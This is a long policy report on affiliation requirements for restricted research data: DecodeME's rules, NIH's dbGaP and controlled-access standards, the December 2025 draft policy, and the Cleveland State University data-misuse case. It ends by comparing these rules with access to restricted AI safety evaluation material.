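# Institutional affiliation requirements for restricted research data, and what they mean for independent AI safety researchers

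## Why data holders ask for an institution

Restricted data are research data that the holder releases only to approved people for approved purposes. Genetic sequences, health records and detailed survey answers are common examples. Many holders also require applicants to work for an organisation that will sign for them and accept legal responsibility for what they do. An unaffiliated researcher, who has no employer or host able to sign, often cannot apply.

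DecodeME, a British study of the genetics of ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome), had a rule of this kind. Its website limits applications to researchers "employed by reputable and bona fide institutions" who can show relevant experience. Under version 3 of its data access policy (DecodeME, 2024), the study's committee assessed the applicant first and did not consider the proposal if the applicant failed. To pass, a person had to work for an academic or commercial scientific institution whose legal department could sign a contract with the University of Edinburgh, and had to use an email address from that institution. DecodeME told participants that people at charities, government departments and companies anywhere in the world could apply. A statistician between jobs could not apply, regardless of the quality of the research question. DecodeME initially offered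 the data until the study's end in August 2025, and a university page from that month, the Institute of Genetics and Cancer's *Data access policy and application form* (2025), still directed applicants to version 3 of the policy.

### How a request works

Procedures vary between data holders, but most requests involve an applicant and a signing official. The applicant, normally a fairly senior researcher, picks a dataset, describes the project and lists the people who will use the data. The signing official, who has the authority to legally bind the institution, then co-signs. At NIAGADS, an American repository for Alzheimer's genetics data, the applicant is typically an assistant professor or above, and the system checks that both the applicant and the signing official have active accounts registered to an institution, according to *Genomic stewardship in Alzheimer’s disease*.

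A data access committee then reviews the request. It can grant access, reject the request or send it back for clarification, according to the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which writes standards for sharing genetic data. DecodeME's committee included researchers, patient and public representatives and one independent member, and normally met every three months. Others are much smaller. The European Genome-phenome Archive's *Need Help?* page defines a committee as "a body of one or more individuals". Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015) looked through the archive's entries for 212 committees in *From the principles of genomic data sharing*. Most entries gave only a contact person, so an outsider could hardly learn who sat on the committee or how it decided.

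After approval, a contract called a data use agreement sets what the recipient may do with the data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) calls its version the Data Use Certification, and FaceBase, a repository that uses it, requires both the researcher and the institution to sign. UMIC's *Data Access Agreement* (2020), from a health data repository in Uganda, has typical terms. The recipient must use the data only for the planned analysis, not try to identify donors, share the data only with the people listed, and destroy it at the end unless the law requires an archive copy.

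The holder may then send a copy, or it may keep the data in an enclave, a secure physical or remote setting where approved people analyse data without taking it away. In Britain this is called a trusted research environment. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule for using one: users bring their code to the data, and only outputs that have passed a risk check can leave.

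### Five jobs for one signature

Under a single affiliation rule, the institution does five jobs: it proves the researcher's identity, vouches for their competence, supplies ethical and security oversight, accepts liability and can punish misuse. Someone else could take over some of these jobs much more easily than others.

Identity is probably the simplest reason data holders ask for an institution. Anyone can type a name into a form, but an institutional login ties the name to a person somebody has hired, and a well-run institution closes the account when that person leaves. *Registered access* (Dyke, Linden and colleagues, 2018) counted 72 countries with some form of shared login system through which a university can confirm a researcher's role to an outside database. The paper is a GA4GH proposal to give people access without reviewing each project, provided someone has checked their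 identity and role and they accept standard terms. Instead of using an institutional login, a clinician can give a medical licence number, or a registered researcher can vouch for a colleague. The precedent cited for vouching is Debian, a volunteer community that maintains operating system software, whose members meet a newcomer in person and check government photo ID before admitting them. In the GA4GH scheme, however, the researcher who vouches must have registered through an institution. Anyone who fits none of these routes would have to ask a data access committee to consider them individually.

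Data holders seldom rely on the employer alone to vouch for competence. The British cohort study ALSPAC defines a bona fide researcher as someone with both professional expertise and a formal affiliation with a research organisation that enforces proper governance, according to the data statement in *Evaluation and comparison of nine growth and development-based measures of pubertal timing*. The usual evidence of expertise is a list of publications. *Evolving data access policy* (Dyke, Saulnier and colleagues, 2016) explains that an epigenetics centre at McGill University in Canada loosened the familiar test of three relevant papers because it can shut out newcomers, people in industry and people in fields that do not prize journal articles. Applicants there could instead describe their experience in up to 300 words, which a committee of four with varied scientific training would judge. University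 applicants were still supposed to be group leaders, so the change did little for outsiders. Other schemes go further. The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, a genomics project active since 2010, sorts its datasets into tiers by sensitivity and registers users who range from unaffiliated researchers to accomplished scientists. Britain's accredited researcher scheme uses individual accreditation, which approves a named person based on their own qualifications, training and undertakings.

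Data holders rely more heavily on the institution for oversight. Shabani and colleagues found that data access committees often decline to add their own ethics review and leave the applicant to obtain approval, sometimes asking for a document from the home institution. Committees are even less able to oversee security, because they are far from the applicant's computers and may lack the technical knowledge to judge them, so the contract makes the institution responsible. Under UMIC's agreement, the recipient institution declares that it has measures equivalent to a set list (encrypted laptops, no USB keys, a review of user accounts every six months), and the repository may ask to inspect the paperwork.

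An unaffiliated researcher has no ethics board or IT department. An enclave removes most of the need for an IT department, because the data never reach the researcher's own machine. DecodeME's policy also includes a route to ethical approval that hardly depends on the researcher's employer. If a project needed no new data or samples from participants, the committee checked whether the study's existing ethical approval already covered it. Only projects that went back to participants always needed separate approval.

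Liability is the hardest of the institution's responsibilities to reassign. Bernier, Knoppers and colleagues (2025), in *Toward ethical provenance tracking*, compared 29 agreements from biomedical research and drafted model clauses from them. Under these clauses, the lead researcher acknowledges the terms, but only the organisation faces legal consequences for a breach. They argue that the threat of liability gives the organisation a reason to take care, while personal liability would deter researchers from using the data. UMIC's contract likewise makes the institution responsible for a breach by anyone on its list of users. Such contracts require an organisation to accept liability. A person could in principle sign alone, but would then carry the risk that the model clause removes, and a data holder who sued could recover little from most private individuals. A more promising substitute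 is a host organisation, which lends its legal standing to a researcher it does not ordinarily employ. However, any of these signatures may protect the holder less than it appears to. Some countries, including the United States, restrict how much liability a research organisation can accept by contract, and Bernier and colleagues limit their clause to what local law permits.

Punishment, unlike liability, falls on the person. A data holder can cut off access or go to court, but only an employer can discipline or dismiss. Even under registered access, where the institution signs nothing, Dyke and colleagues expect that after a serious breach someone would contact the researcher's employer and ask for measures like those used for plagiarism. Other sanctions can reach people without employers. Geneticists were discussing them in 2009, after a study had shown that pooled genetic statistics could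 reveal whether a known person had taken part in a project. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) collects that debate. In it, a consortium called P3G proposed a permit and a registry of users, with a breach barring the offender from every database in the scheme. Martin Bobrow, a medical geneticist at Cambridge, wanted clear legal penalties for deliberately re-identifying people. Both sanctions would affect an unaffiliated researcher, although P3G's permit required formal proof of institutional status.

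It is uncertain how much any of this deters violations. In the same debate, the Harvard geneticist George Church objected that a form signed by researchers and their administrators does not begin to guarantee compliance, since even people with security clearance occasionally carry classified data out of the building. Shabani and colleagues, writing in 2015, knew of only a few reported violations, mainly of rules about when users could publish. But biobanks have limited capacity to monitor compliance, as *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks* points out, so a short list of known breaches is weak evidence in either direction.

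### The circularity objection

The main complaint against affiliation rules is that they are circular. A researcher needs an affiliation to get data, data to produce preliminary work, and preliminary work to win the funding or post that would provide the affiliation. *Independent researchers in east Asian surgical research* (Che and Gong, 2026) makes this argument about China, Japan and South Korea, where unaffiliated researchers are also blocked from funding. China's national science foundation takes applications only through a registered host institution, applicants for Japan's KAKENHI research grants must belong to an eligible institution, and individuals cannot apply alone to the programmes that South Korea's research foundation manages. DecodeME tied data access directly to funding by requiring applicants to confirm that their project already had enough.

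How hard it is to break out of this circle depends on the field. Japan publishes aggregate statistics from its national health insurance claims for anyone to use, and a newcomer might build a first paper on data like these. That first step isn't available in fields where the only useful records are restricted. Che and Gong do not estimate how many people the rules keep out, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that admitting them would improve research. The rules alone are enough to show that the circle exists.

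Controlled access also discourages people who qualify for it. Greenbaum, Sboner and colleagues (2011) noted in *Genomics and Privacy* that the International Cancer Genome Consortium had approved seven projects for its controlled data in about ten months, while roughly 1,000 investigators a month were viewing a single openly published genome. The comparison overstates the advantage of open data, because viewing a web page takes far less commitment than running a project. They also argued that the paperwork burdens small labs most, which seems right, and even those labs have institutional support that independent researchers lack.

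Data holders can reply that they cannot investigate every applicant. GA4GH reports that committees already struggle to verify who applicants are, and *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* argues that releasing data to people whose identity nobody has checked raises the risk of misuse and damages public trust. An applicant's employer has already done part of the checking at its own expense. This is a good reason to use affiliation as a filter, but a weaker reason to make it the only route to access, because somebody still has to decide which institutions count. Dyke and colleagues found in their work on registered access that this was often harder and more controversial than checking individuals.

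Data holders can also defend the requirement by appealing to consent. DecodeME told participants that it would share data only with researchers from reputable scientific institutions, and 86% of participants agreed to share. Giving their records to a researcher without such an institution would break that promise, however able the researcher. This seems a nearly decisive reason to keep the rule for data already collected. It is a weaker reason to adopt the rule in future studies, because holders can choose what to promise. As DecodeME's policy summarises it, the consent form asked about sharing with other researchers in studies that DecodeME approved, and did not mention where those researchers worked. A new study could promise participants that every data user will be accountable, and explain how it would hold unaffiliated researchers to account.

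Che and Gong would accept that bargain. They grant that a researcher without an employer may have nobody to monitor the work or punish misconduct, and they want the same ethical standards for everyone. Their safeguards are enclaves, analysis plans registered in advance, the data holder's right to audit, and a formal agreement that assigns responsibility, through either visiting status at an institution or a professional body. Much of the remaining disagreement is about cost, since an employer's checks are free to the data holder but somebody has to pay for each substitute.

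AI safety now faces the same problem, because some evidence about AI systems is dangerous to publish. Restricted evaluation material consists of prompts, transcripts, methods or results of safety tests that their owners withhold because they could help someone cause harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for instance, publishes overall grades but reserves the full records for authorised auditors and researchers. One proposed way to share such material is controlled access like that used in genomics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a four-level scale of disclosure, with one level at which vetted third parties receive sensitive prompts or test records under agreed terms. Bloomfield and colleagues want health-research enclaves to be the template for controlling access to hazardous pathogen data that could train dangerous biological models.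 The analogy with genomics is imperfect. Many safety tests involve no human participants, so the argument from consent does not apply to them. A serious leak could also harm people who have no connection with the research, on a scale that no university could compensate. A liable institution is therefore worth less here, while careful checks on the person and control over every copy are worth more.

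## dbGaP: the signing official and the NIH access standard

NIH releases restricted human genetic data through the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds studies that compare people's genes with their traits and illnesses. Many other NIH repositories of genetic data send applicants to dbGaP. An applicant needs an employer, a senior permanent post there, and colleagues to fill two other roles on the form. In September 2025 NIH announced a similar standard for its other controlled-access repositories, and three months later it proposed access controls for many more kinds of data.

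### From eRA account to close-out

An applicant from outside NIH first needs an account in eRA Commons, the online system NIH uses to administer grants. dbGaP takes the signing official's details from eRA, so the applicant's organisation has to be set up there too.

The applicant then chooses datasets and writes a research use statement, one or two paragraphs describing the project's objectives, study design and analysis plan, and how the project fits the limits set by participants' consent. The applicant also names an IT director, normally a senior computing official who can vouch for the institution's systems. Anyone who plans to analyse the data on a commercial cloud service may have to add a statement naming the provider and its security standard. If NIH approves the project, it posts the applicant's name, institution and research use statement on the dbGaP website, with a summary for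 non-specialists.

dbGaP sends the finished request to the signing official, who can co-sign it or return it for changes. The data access committee sees it only after the signature. Every dataset has a committee responsible for it, so a request for several datasets may go to several committees. A committee may ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or if the results could stigmatise a group.

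NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* lists the most common reasons for rejection. Some applicants send an ethics approval letter that does not meet the dataset's requirements, or propose research that the consent limits do not allow. Others include collaborators from another institution, leave out the IT director, or name themselves as signing official or IT director. Applicants from small organisations are especially likely to name themselves, because they have few other people to name.

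Approval lasts at most one year. To renew it, the researcher reports on progress, even if there has been none, and on any publications, intellectual property and violations of the terms. NIH also checks the identities of the researcher and signing official again. To close the project, the researcher files a similar report and destroys the data. The institution may keep encrypted copies of the minimum data it needs to satisfy retention rules or let others check published results, but nobody may use those copies to answer a new question.

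Approval is tied to the researcher's employer, so a researcher who changes employer must close the project before moving, and the new employer has to sign a new request. A geneticist who leaves a university to work independently therefore loses access to the data, even though their qualifications haven't changed.

### What the institution promises

In NIH's Data Use Certification, the institution certifies that the research use statement is truthful, and that the investigator is eligible to do independent research and has no known sanctions from the institution, funders or regulators. The signing official assures NIH that the project has any ethics approval it needs, and that the offices responsible for human subjects, computing and technology transfer have reviewed NIH's genomic data policy and agree with its principles.

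The institution and its users also accept the usual bans on identifying participants and passing data to people outside the request. They agree to follow NIH's security standard and never sell the data. Users agree not to generate anything that could reveal who participants are, such as a facial image predicted from DNA.

The institution and investigator must notify NIH of an incident within 24 hours of identifying it. The institution then has three business days to send a detailed written report on what happened, what it has done in response and how it will prevent a repeat. NIH can conduct its own investigation, immediately suspend or revoke access to every dataset covered by its genomic data policy, and end the agreement at any time for any reason. Under the agreement, repeated violations may also lead to unspecified "further compliance measures" against the institution. For data outside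 the genomic policy, NIH's standard terms also mention seeking a court injunction.

Under the agreement, neither side indemnifies the other, and each is liable only for losses that arise from its own activities. An institution's ability to pay compensation therefore does little to explain why NIH requires institutional affiliation. NIH's power to cut off access explains more. If NIH finds that an institution has broken the terms, it can suspend access to all the genomic datasets, so one careless laboratory could in principle cause a whole university to lose access. This gives the university a strong reason to supervise its staff, whereas a lone researcher would risk only their own access.

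The weakness is that NIH mostly relies on the institution to notice and report problems. Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State University, broke the terms on dbGaP data despite the signatures. *Human Genomic Data*, a US Government Accountability Office report that NIH cites in its later proposals, recommended that NIH proactively monitor researchers' compliance.

### Who can make a request

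NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) sets out the criteria in detail. The person making the request must satisfy all of these:

- They are a permanent employee, at a level equivalent to a professor of any grade (tenure-track or not) or a senior researcher. Laboratory technicians and trainees do not qualify.
- They use an email address that belongs to their institution or corporation. Repositories must reject requests from personal addresses such as Gmail accounts.
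- They directly oversee laboratory staff and trainees.
- They are accountable for making sure that everyone follows the access agreement and the institution's own policies.
- They hold only one role on the request. The requester, signing official and IT director must be three different people.

The signing official must belong to the requester's institution, have authority to legally bind it in administrative matters, and use one of its email addresses. They must also attest that the requester works there and meets the criteria above.

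These rules also prevent many university researchers from applying. Postdoctoral fellows and graduate students count as trainees, so they can use the data only on a project that an eligible researcher oversees. An unaffiliated researcher has neither an employer nor such a supervisor. A postdoc whose supervisor isn't interested in a question faces much the same obstacle to studying it.

The guidebook allows some judgement about rank, since the level is "equivalent to, but not limited to" that of a professor. It allows less about employment. A senior scientist on a fixed-term contract would seem not to qualify, and neither would a permanent professor who works alone.

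Unaffiliated researchers cannot avoid the affiliation requirement by joining someone else's project. Collaborators at the requester's own institution can be listed on the request, but an outside collaborator must submit a separate one with exactly the same title and research description, signed by their own institution. Alternatively, both researchers and both signing officials can sign a single request. NIH also defines a collaborator as a permanent employee at professor or senior researcher level, so an unaffiliated expert does not qualify.

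The Data Use Certification allows a contractor to use the data under the investigator's direct oversight. The investigator must describe the service in the request, and NIH gives data cleaning as an example. But contractors who are scientific collaborators from outside the requesting institution must file their own request. An independent statistician could perhaps prepare a dataset under contract, but could not use this route to pursue their own research question. A host organisation would help only if it gave the researcher a post that met the employment criteria.

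NIH's reliance on employers to prove identity may be easier to change. Under the guidebook's long-term plan, repositories will use a common NIH login with stronger identity checks. In the meantime, they can check that the requester's and signing official's email addresses match the institution's domain, and can search for the applicant's published papers. A matching domain is fairly weak evidence, since anyone can register one. NIH says it is strengthening these checks with services including Login.gov, the US government's sign-in system, and ID.me, a private identity-verification company. Both can verify the identity of someone who has no employer. That leaves supervision, security and accountability as the remaining reasons for the employment rule.

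### Two small nonprofits apply

A dbGaP request needs three different people: one to make the request, one to sign as the organisation's legal representative, and one to serve as IT director. If a nonprofit is staffed only by two scientists, its request would fail whatever its scientific merit.

Hiring an IT director would fix that problem but might not be enough. The director would need an address at the nonprofit and, under the Data Use Certification, the authority to make its users follow the security rules. The requester would still need staff to oversee, and their only colleagues would be the signing official and the IT director. On a natural reading of the criteria, the smallest organisation that could apply has about four people.

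A five-person nonprofit could meet the written requirements. Its research director would make the request and supervise two analysts, its executive director would sign, and its fifth employee would run the computers. The guidebook refers throughout to an "institution or corporation" and does not require a minimum size or university status.

A committee might still doubt that two analysts at a policy nonprofit are laboratory staff, or that the person who looks after five laptops is a senior IT official. The signing official would have to give assurances about a human subjects office and a technology transfer office that the nonprofit does not have. Some datasets also require approval from a local ethics board, which the nonprofit would have to arrange. NIH can reject a request at its discretion, even if it meets the written criteria.

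Before any of this, the nonprofit has to register with eRA. NIH's instructions for dbGaP applicants require an eRA account but give no fee or processing time for registering an organisation, so this step is hard to budget for, although meeting the security standard is likely to cost far more.

### The price of the security standard

NIH requires all users to attest that their institution complies with NIST SP 800-171, a standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for universities and businesses that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025) counts 110 security controls in 14 families, and describes implementing and maintaining them as "time consuming and expensive". Users outside the United States who cannot meet the NIST standard may use the international standards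 ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 instead.

Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at the University of California San Diego, wrote in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) that her university had received a quote of about $100,000 up front and $80,000 a year for an enclave that met all 110 controls. She added that setting one up typically takes 8 to 12 months, and that smaller institutions face even higher costs relative to their size.

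At those prices, the five-person nonprofit would spend about $180,000 in the first year and $340,000 over three years. The delay is also a problem because approval lasts no more than 12 months. If the nonprofit started building only after NIH approved its request, it could have nowhere to put the data for most or all of its first year of access.

This is one quote from one large university, so it is only a rough guide. A five-person group might manage with a much smaller system, or rent one. The attestation is also less demanding than the list of 110 controls suggests. ABCD Study's *NIST attestation language* (2026) gives the wording that applicants accept for the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, a large NIH-funded project. Under this wording, an institution counts as compliant if it has a plan of action and milestones, a document setting out how it will fix its remaining security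 gaps. Writing the plan is much cheaper than fixing the gaps, although the institution then has to carry it out.

The ABCD wording also covers institutions that neither comply nor have a plan to comply. Their researchers must acknowledge this and may not download the data or store it locally, which implies that they could still work with it on a compliant platform. Where the repository offers such a platform, using it is probably the most realistic option for a small nonprofit, because the platform's operator does most of the security work.

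Affiliation usually gives university researchers practical help with these choices as well as a signature. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* directs staff to secure research environments that the university has already approved for NIH data. A professor there still has to complete the forms and get the institution's approval, but does not have to build a computing facility.

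### From dbGaP to all NIH controlled-access repositories

Before NIH adopted it, the security standard had mainly affected universities with contracts from the Department of Defense and NASA, for which it had been mandatory since 2018, according to CASC (2025), a coalition of academic computing centres. In July 2024, NIH announced that users of its restricted genomic data would also have to meet the standard from 25 January 2025. Universities wanted more time. NIH refused to move the date but allowed some deviations from the controls, according to *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) by COGR, an association of research institutions.

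NIH (2025) extended the approach beyond genomics in notice NOT-OD-25-159, dated 24 September 2025. The notice and the guidebook that accompanies it cover any NIH-supported repository or access system that stores research data long term or provides access to it, if federal employees review requests before granting them. By June 2026 the rules applied to 43 repositories, according to USC's *NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026).

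NIH's original notice gave two deadlines, but NIH later moved them. *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards*, a presentation by an NIH policy official (Jacobs, 2026), set out three later phases.

| Requirements | Date in the September 2025 notice | Date in the April 2026 presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal documentation and access procedures | 1 November 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
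| Data submission and security | 25 February 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
| Public information about datasets and their uses | 25 February 2026 | Autumn 2026 |

Under the revised schedule, repositories had to apply the criteria for requesters and signing officials from 27 January 2026, because those criteria are part of the access procedures. A repository that cannot meet the standard must suspend access until it can, move its data to a repository that meets it, or ask NIH to lift the controls on particular datasets. NIH will not currently consider lifting them for human genomic data and several related types. Removing federal employees from its review process does not exempt a repository from the standard.

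Consistency was one of NIH's main aims. Jacobs traced the policy to a 2021 finding by an NIH working group that the agency had no common framework for access and managed risk inconsistently, and that the bodies overseeing its repositories communicated little. These are real problems, and a single procedure should save time for researchers who use several repositories. But differences between repositories may have helped people whom dbGaP turned away, since another repository could have had a looser rule about who could apply. Under the common standard, someone who fails the employment test at one NIH repository will probably fail it at all of them.

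The notice also cites national security, particularly the risk that foreign adversaries could obtain Americans' health data. This is a better argument for checking identities and securing computers than for requiring a permanent senior post. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) had already barred institutions in countries of concern in April 2025. An American researcher working alone poses a different risk because nobody supervises them. NIH could partly address that risk by keeping the data in an enclave and checking what leaves it.

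### The December 2025 draft policy

The September standard governs repositories that already control access. In December NIH (2025) proposed a Controlled-Access Data Policy that would decide which data need controls to begin with. It would apply to new data about people from all NIH-supported research. The types of data that would need controlled access are:

- genomic, epigenomic, proteomic and transcriptomic data, which describe a person's DNA, the chemical marks that regulate it, their proteins and the activity of their genes
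- personal health data, personal financial data and individual-level clinical trial data
- certain combinations of personal identifiers, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and locations precise to within 1,000 metres
- images of the face or head, including brain scans

Researchers could still share these data openly if participants had explicitly consented to this and the institution judged the risk very low. They could also do so if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it. The draft would not require controls on data that researchers had shared before the policy took effect.

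Under NIH's draft, a repository would not count as controlled-access if it only asks users to register or only offers them non-binding guidance. This is one of the most important provisions for people without an institution. Most open repositories currently require no advance approval and let people in once they agree to the terms of use, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human-data access policy* (2026). An independent researcher can therefore use them on the same terms as a professor. Under the draft, new brain scans from NIH-funded studies would generally have to go to a repository with stricter checks. Registered access would probably not qualify either, because it does not review individual projects and the draft requires requests to be reviewed before access.

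The draft would not, however, extend the full dbGaP employment test to every repository. NIH repositories that follow the September standard would automatically comply, but others could qualify by reviewing requests in advance, authenticating requesters' identities, restricting sharing with countries of concern and using a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171. These four minimum conditions do not mention an employer or a signing official. A university or charity could therefore run a compliant enclave that accepted unaffiliated researchers after checking their identity and their project, though it is unclear whether anyone would fund it.

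NIH took comments until 18 March 2026 and published 142 of them. Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that scientists in places with fewer resources could not readily meet the NIST requirements, so applying them to de-identified data effectively prevented sharing. Tapert argued that the standard was too broad for data already de-identified and protected by contract. She proposed matching security to the sensitivity of the data. She also wanted NIH to host a shared enclave, or to let one institution maintain an enclave and give collaborators access under a standard agreement.

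Tapert's proposals would remove much of the cost for a small nonprofit. They would not by themselves help someone with no institution, because NIH's own repositories would still require a permanent employee and a signing official. Tapert and Uddin were both mainly concerned with poorly funded institutions.

Dan Elton of the Metascience Observatory, a nonprofit research organisation, made a more radical suggestion, that federal agencies be able to publish genetic data from people who gave full consent after being advised of the risks, with no access system or limits on use. He cited the Harvard Personal Genome Project, whose participants have made their genetic data freely available. The draft's exception for explicit consent already goes some way towards this. This approach would let unaffiliated researchers use the data without special treatment, but only for studies whose participants were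 willing to accept the loss of privacy.

Other critics questioned whether the policy would reduce much risk. The ABCD consortium told The Transmitter that the policy would cover nearly all NIH-funded human research, even when nobody could realistically identify the participants. The group estimated that bringing repositories up to the security standard could cost each institution hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and predicted that early-career researchers and those at poorer institutions would suffer most. Anita Jwa of Stanford University, who works with the open brain-imaging platform OpenNeuro, said that controlling access to all brain scans was disproportionate when researchers had properly removed identifying features. She accepted that some datasets need controls, such as those that show signs of a rare disease.

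These critics have an interest in the outcome, because their own projects would have to pay for compliance or change how they share data. Their objection is still persuasive for low-risk data. The draft would apply the same minimum conditions to a carefully de-identified brain scan as to a person's genome, although the chance of identifying someone may be very different. A system with several levels of protection would be harder to administer, but it could leave the least sensitive data open to anyone who registers.

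NIH had not finalised the policy by November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules. If NIH adopts the draft as written, a growing share of new NIH-funded studies will be available only to researchers whose access requests are approved. Independent researchers will not suddenly lose the open data they use now.

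## The Cleveland State University case: what the institution's signature did and did not prevent

Bryan Pesta held the kind of post NIH expects of a dbGaP applicant. He joined Cleveland State University (CSU) in Ohio in 1998, earned tenure in 2010 and became a full professor in 2016. He then used restricted genetic data on American children for research on race and intelligence that he had not described to NIH. NIH banned him for three years, CSU dismissed him in 2022, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 4 November 2025. Judge Helene White set out the facts in detail in *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ. et al*.

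### Three requests and one paper

In March 2018 Pesta met John Fuerst, and the two discussed a project on race and IQ and how to get data for it. They wanted a study that had followed the cognitive and mental health development of around 10,000 adolescents in the Philadelphia area. Pesta made three requests for it, which he later testified that he and Fuerst had drafted together:

- In April 2018 he proposed to study whether general cognitive ability differs between the sexes.
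- In July he proposed to study whether genetic ancestry predicts mental health.
- In September he proposed to test how well polygenic scores, which combine many genetic variants to predict a trait, work across ethnic groups. The traits were schizophrenia and educational attainment, although one part of the form also mentioned intelligence.

Emails from Pesta's later lawsuit suggest that the first proposal was a pretext. Fuerst had told him that focusing on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race, according to a New York Times investigation by McIntire (2026), *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*.

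Pesta was more open with his employer. Eight days before the third request, he asked CSU for a paid sabbatical to study why some groups of people are smarter than others and whether ancestry predicts cognitive ability. CSU approved it. The university could therefore have spotted the mismatch almost a year before the paper came out, but apparently nobody compared the sabbatical request with the data requests.

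On 30 August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst, Jordan Lasker and Emil Kirkegaard published *Global Ancestry and Cognitive Ability*. It presented genetics as a possible partial explanation for differences in average intelligence between African Americans and European Americans. Mainstream geneticists reject the group's work as biased and unscientific. The paper's only measure of the children's social and economic circumstances was their parents' education.

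Pesta had renewed his second request the day before publication without mentioning the paper, which the journal had already accepted. Without NIH's approval, he had also uploaded data to a server in the Netherlands to predict the children's skin, hair and eye colour from their DNA. He analysed the data on a personal computer, although he had told CSU that he would use a university laptop.

### Investigation and dismissal

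Researchers at other institutions complained to CSU within weeks, and on 19 September 2019 NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the Philadelphia data. CSU left the matter to NIH and kept certifying his compliance in new requests and renewals in late 2019 and 2020, even though one complaint had warned that he might have uploaded data to a foreign website. White concluded that CSU officials were at most negligent. NIH approved a renewal and two other requests during the same period.

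In May 2021 NIH found that Pesta had done research outside the scope of his second request, shared data with the unapproved Dutch service and failed to report the 2019 paper. It barred him from requesting or using dbGaP data for three years. CSU's provost, Laura Bloomberg, called this the most serious penalty NIH had ever imposed on a lead researcher. NIH rejected his appeal that August and added violations because Fuerst appeared to have the data and refused to destroy them.

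CSU then ran its own investigation, and its committee agreed that Pesta had used the data without authorisation. The committee also found that his name was on a paper published after NIH had refused permission, that he lacked ethical approval for uses outside the agreement, and that he had used outside money without CSU's approval. The money came from a nonprofit that he and Fuerst ran, and it paid for a computer and some of Fuerst's expenses. A second panel, which included union representatives, unanimously supported dismissal, and CSU dismissed Pesta in February 2022. His union declined to take the case to arbitration, citing overwhelming evidence against him.

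### Pesta's claim of retaliation

Pesta believes that CSU punished him for his conclusions. In Quillette's *And Yet it May (Or May Not) Move* (2022), he presented the case as outsiders bringing allegations against a long-serving professor, and the article warned against letting ideological campaigns discourage controversial research. He sued CSU officials, alleging that they had violated his right to free speech. He argued that he had not knowingly broken the rules, that his research had changed direction over time, and that his third request covered the new topic.

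Pesta had some evidence of bias and poor procedure. One committee member had urged colleagues to say more strongly that the research was unethical. Another testified that the committee never passed Pesta's questions to the witnesses, which White called concerning. She also accepted that CSU's conflict-of-interest policy might be unclear about payments from nonprofits.

The court still ruled against him, for two reasons. It found no evidence from which a rational jury could conclude that the paper's content had helped motivate the investigation or dismissal. The committee had left out much of the disputed language, and CSU had not objected to the topic when it approved his sabbatical. The court also held that CSU would have dismissed him anyway, because he had handled genetic data carelessly, misled NIH and damaged CSU's standing with an agency it relied on. Because these two findings settled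 the case, the court did not decide whether the Constitution protected the paper.

The second reason is persuasive, particularly because Pesta admitted uploading the data without approval. But his complaint about the treatment of his subject has some basis. NIH discourages research that could stigmatise groups, and Pesta's collaborators believed it would reject an honest proposal. *The Activist Veto* (Jerrard, 2026), published by the National Association of Scholars, describes the reaction to the group's work as an activist outcry for censorship. The treatment of the subject could be a reason to change NIH's criteria, but it does not excuse a misleading application. Still, a paper on a less contentious subject might have escaped scrutiny, so enforcement that depends on complaints will probably fall hardest on controversial research.

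### The co-authors

None of the three co-authors was eligible to request the data. Pesta writes in *How to lose tenure with one sentence* that they were not university employees. McIntire describes Fuerst as a graduate student from North Carolina, Kirkegaard as a right-wing blogger in Denmark, and Lasker as a frequent writer on race and intelligence under the name Crémieux.

Some of them did have affiliations. *Genomic ancestry, cognitive ability and parental social status*, a conference poster about a different sample of roughly 1,500 children, lists Kirkegaard and Fuerst at the Ulster Institute for Social Research in London. The conference programme from ISIR (2019), an intelligence research society, also lists Kirkegaard there. Pesta told NIH that everyone in the group belonged to a nonprofit organisation. An affiliation like this can appear on a paper without assuring NIH that anyone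 supervises the researcher.

Fuerst got access by working under Pesta. According to Pesta, NIH had told Fuerst that he did not need his own application because he was Pesta's research assistant. One eligible professor was therefore enough to bring in a collaborator who could not have applied himself. Pesta said that Lasker and Kirkegaard had no access to the restricted data.

Nobody seems to know whether all the copies are gone. Pesta said he had destroyed his, but could not say whether Fuerst had made another from the computer in Pesta's home. Fuerst declined to speak to CSU's committee and continued publishing. After Pesta's dismissal, a paper by Fuerst and Hu (2023) still listed CSU as one of Fuerst's affiliations, although authors normally supply these details themselves. *Admixture Regression, Cognitive Ability, and Educational Attainment* (Shibaev and Fuerst, May 2026) presents a similar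 analysis using Add Health, another American study.

### The ABCD data

McIntire reported in January 2026 that the group had also used data from the ABCD Study of adolescent brain development. The study covers more than 11,000 American children, who had brain scans and clinical tests and gave DNA samples. The Philadelphia study covers about 9,500 more, for a total of over 20,000.

The group also got the ABCD data through Pesta. NIH approved his request about a year after ordering him to stop work on the Philadelphia data, while it was still investigating him. It did not answer McIntire's question about why it had approved the request. NIH suspended his access to all its repositories in 2021, before he had published anything from ABCD, but this did not stop his collaborators from using the data. The group has used it in at least 16 papers claiming biological evidence for racial differences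 in intelligence. Pesta denies misleading NIH.

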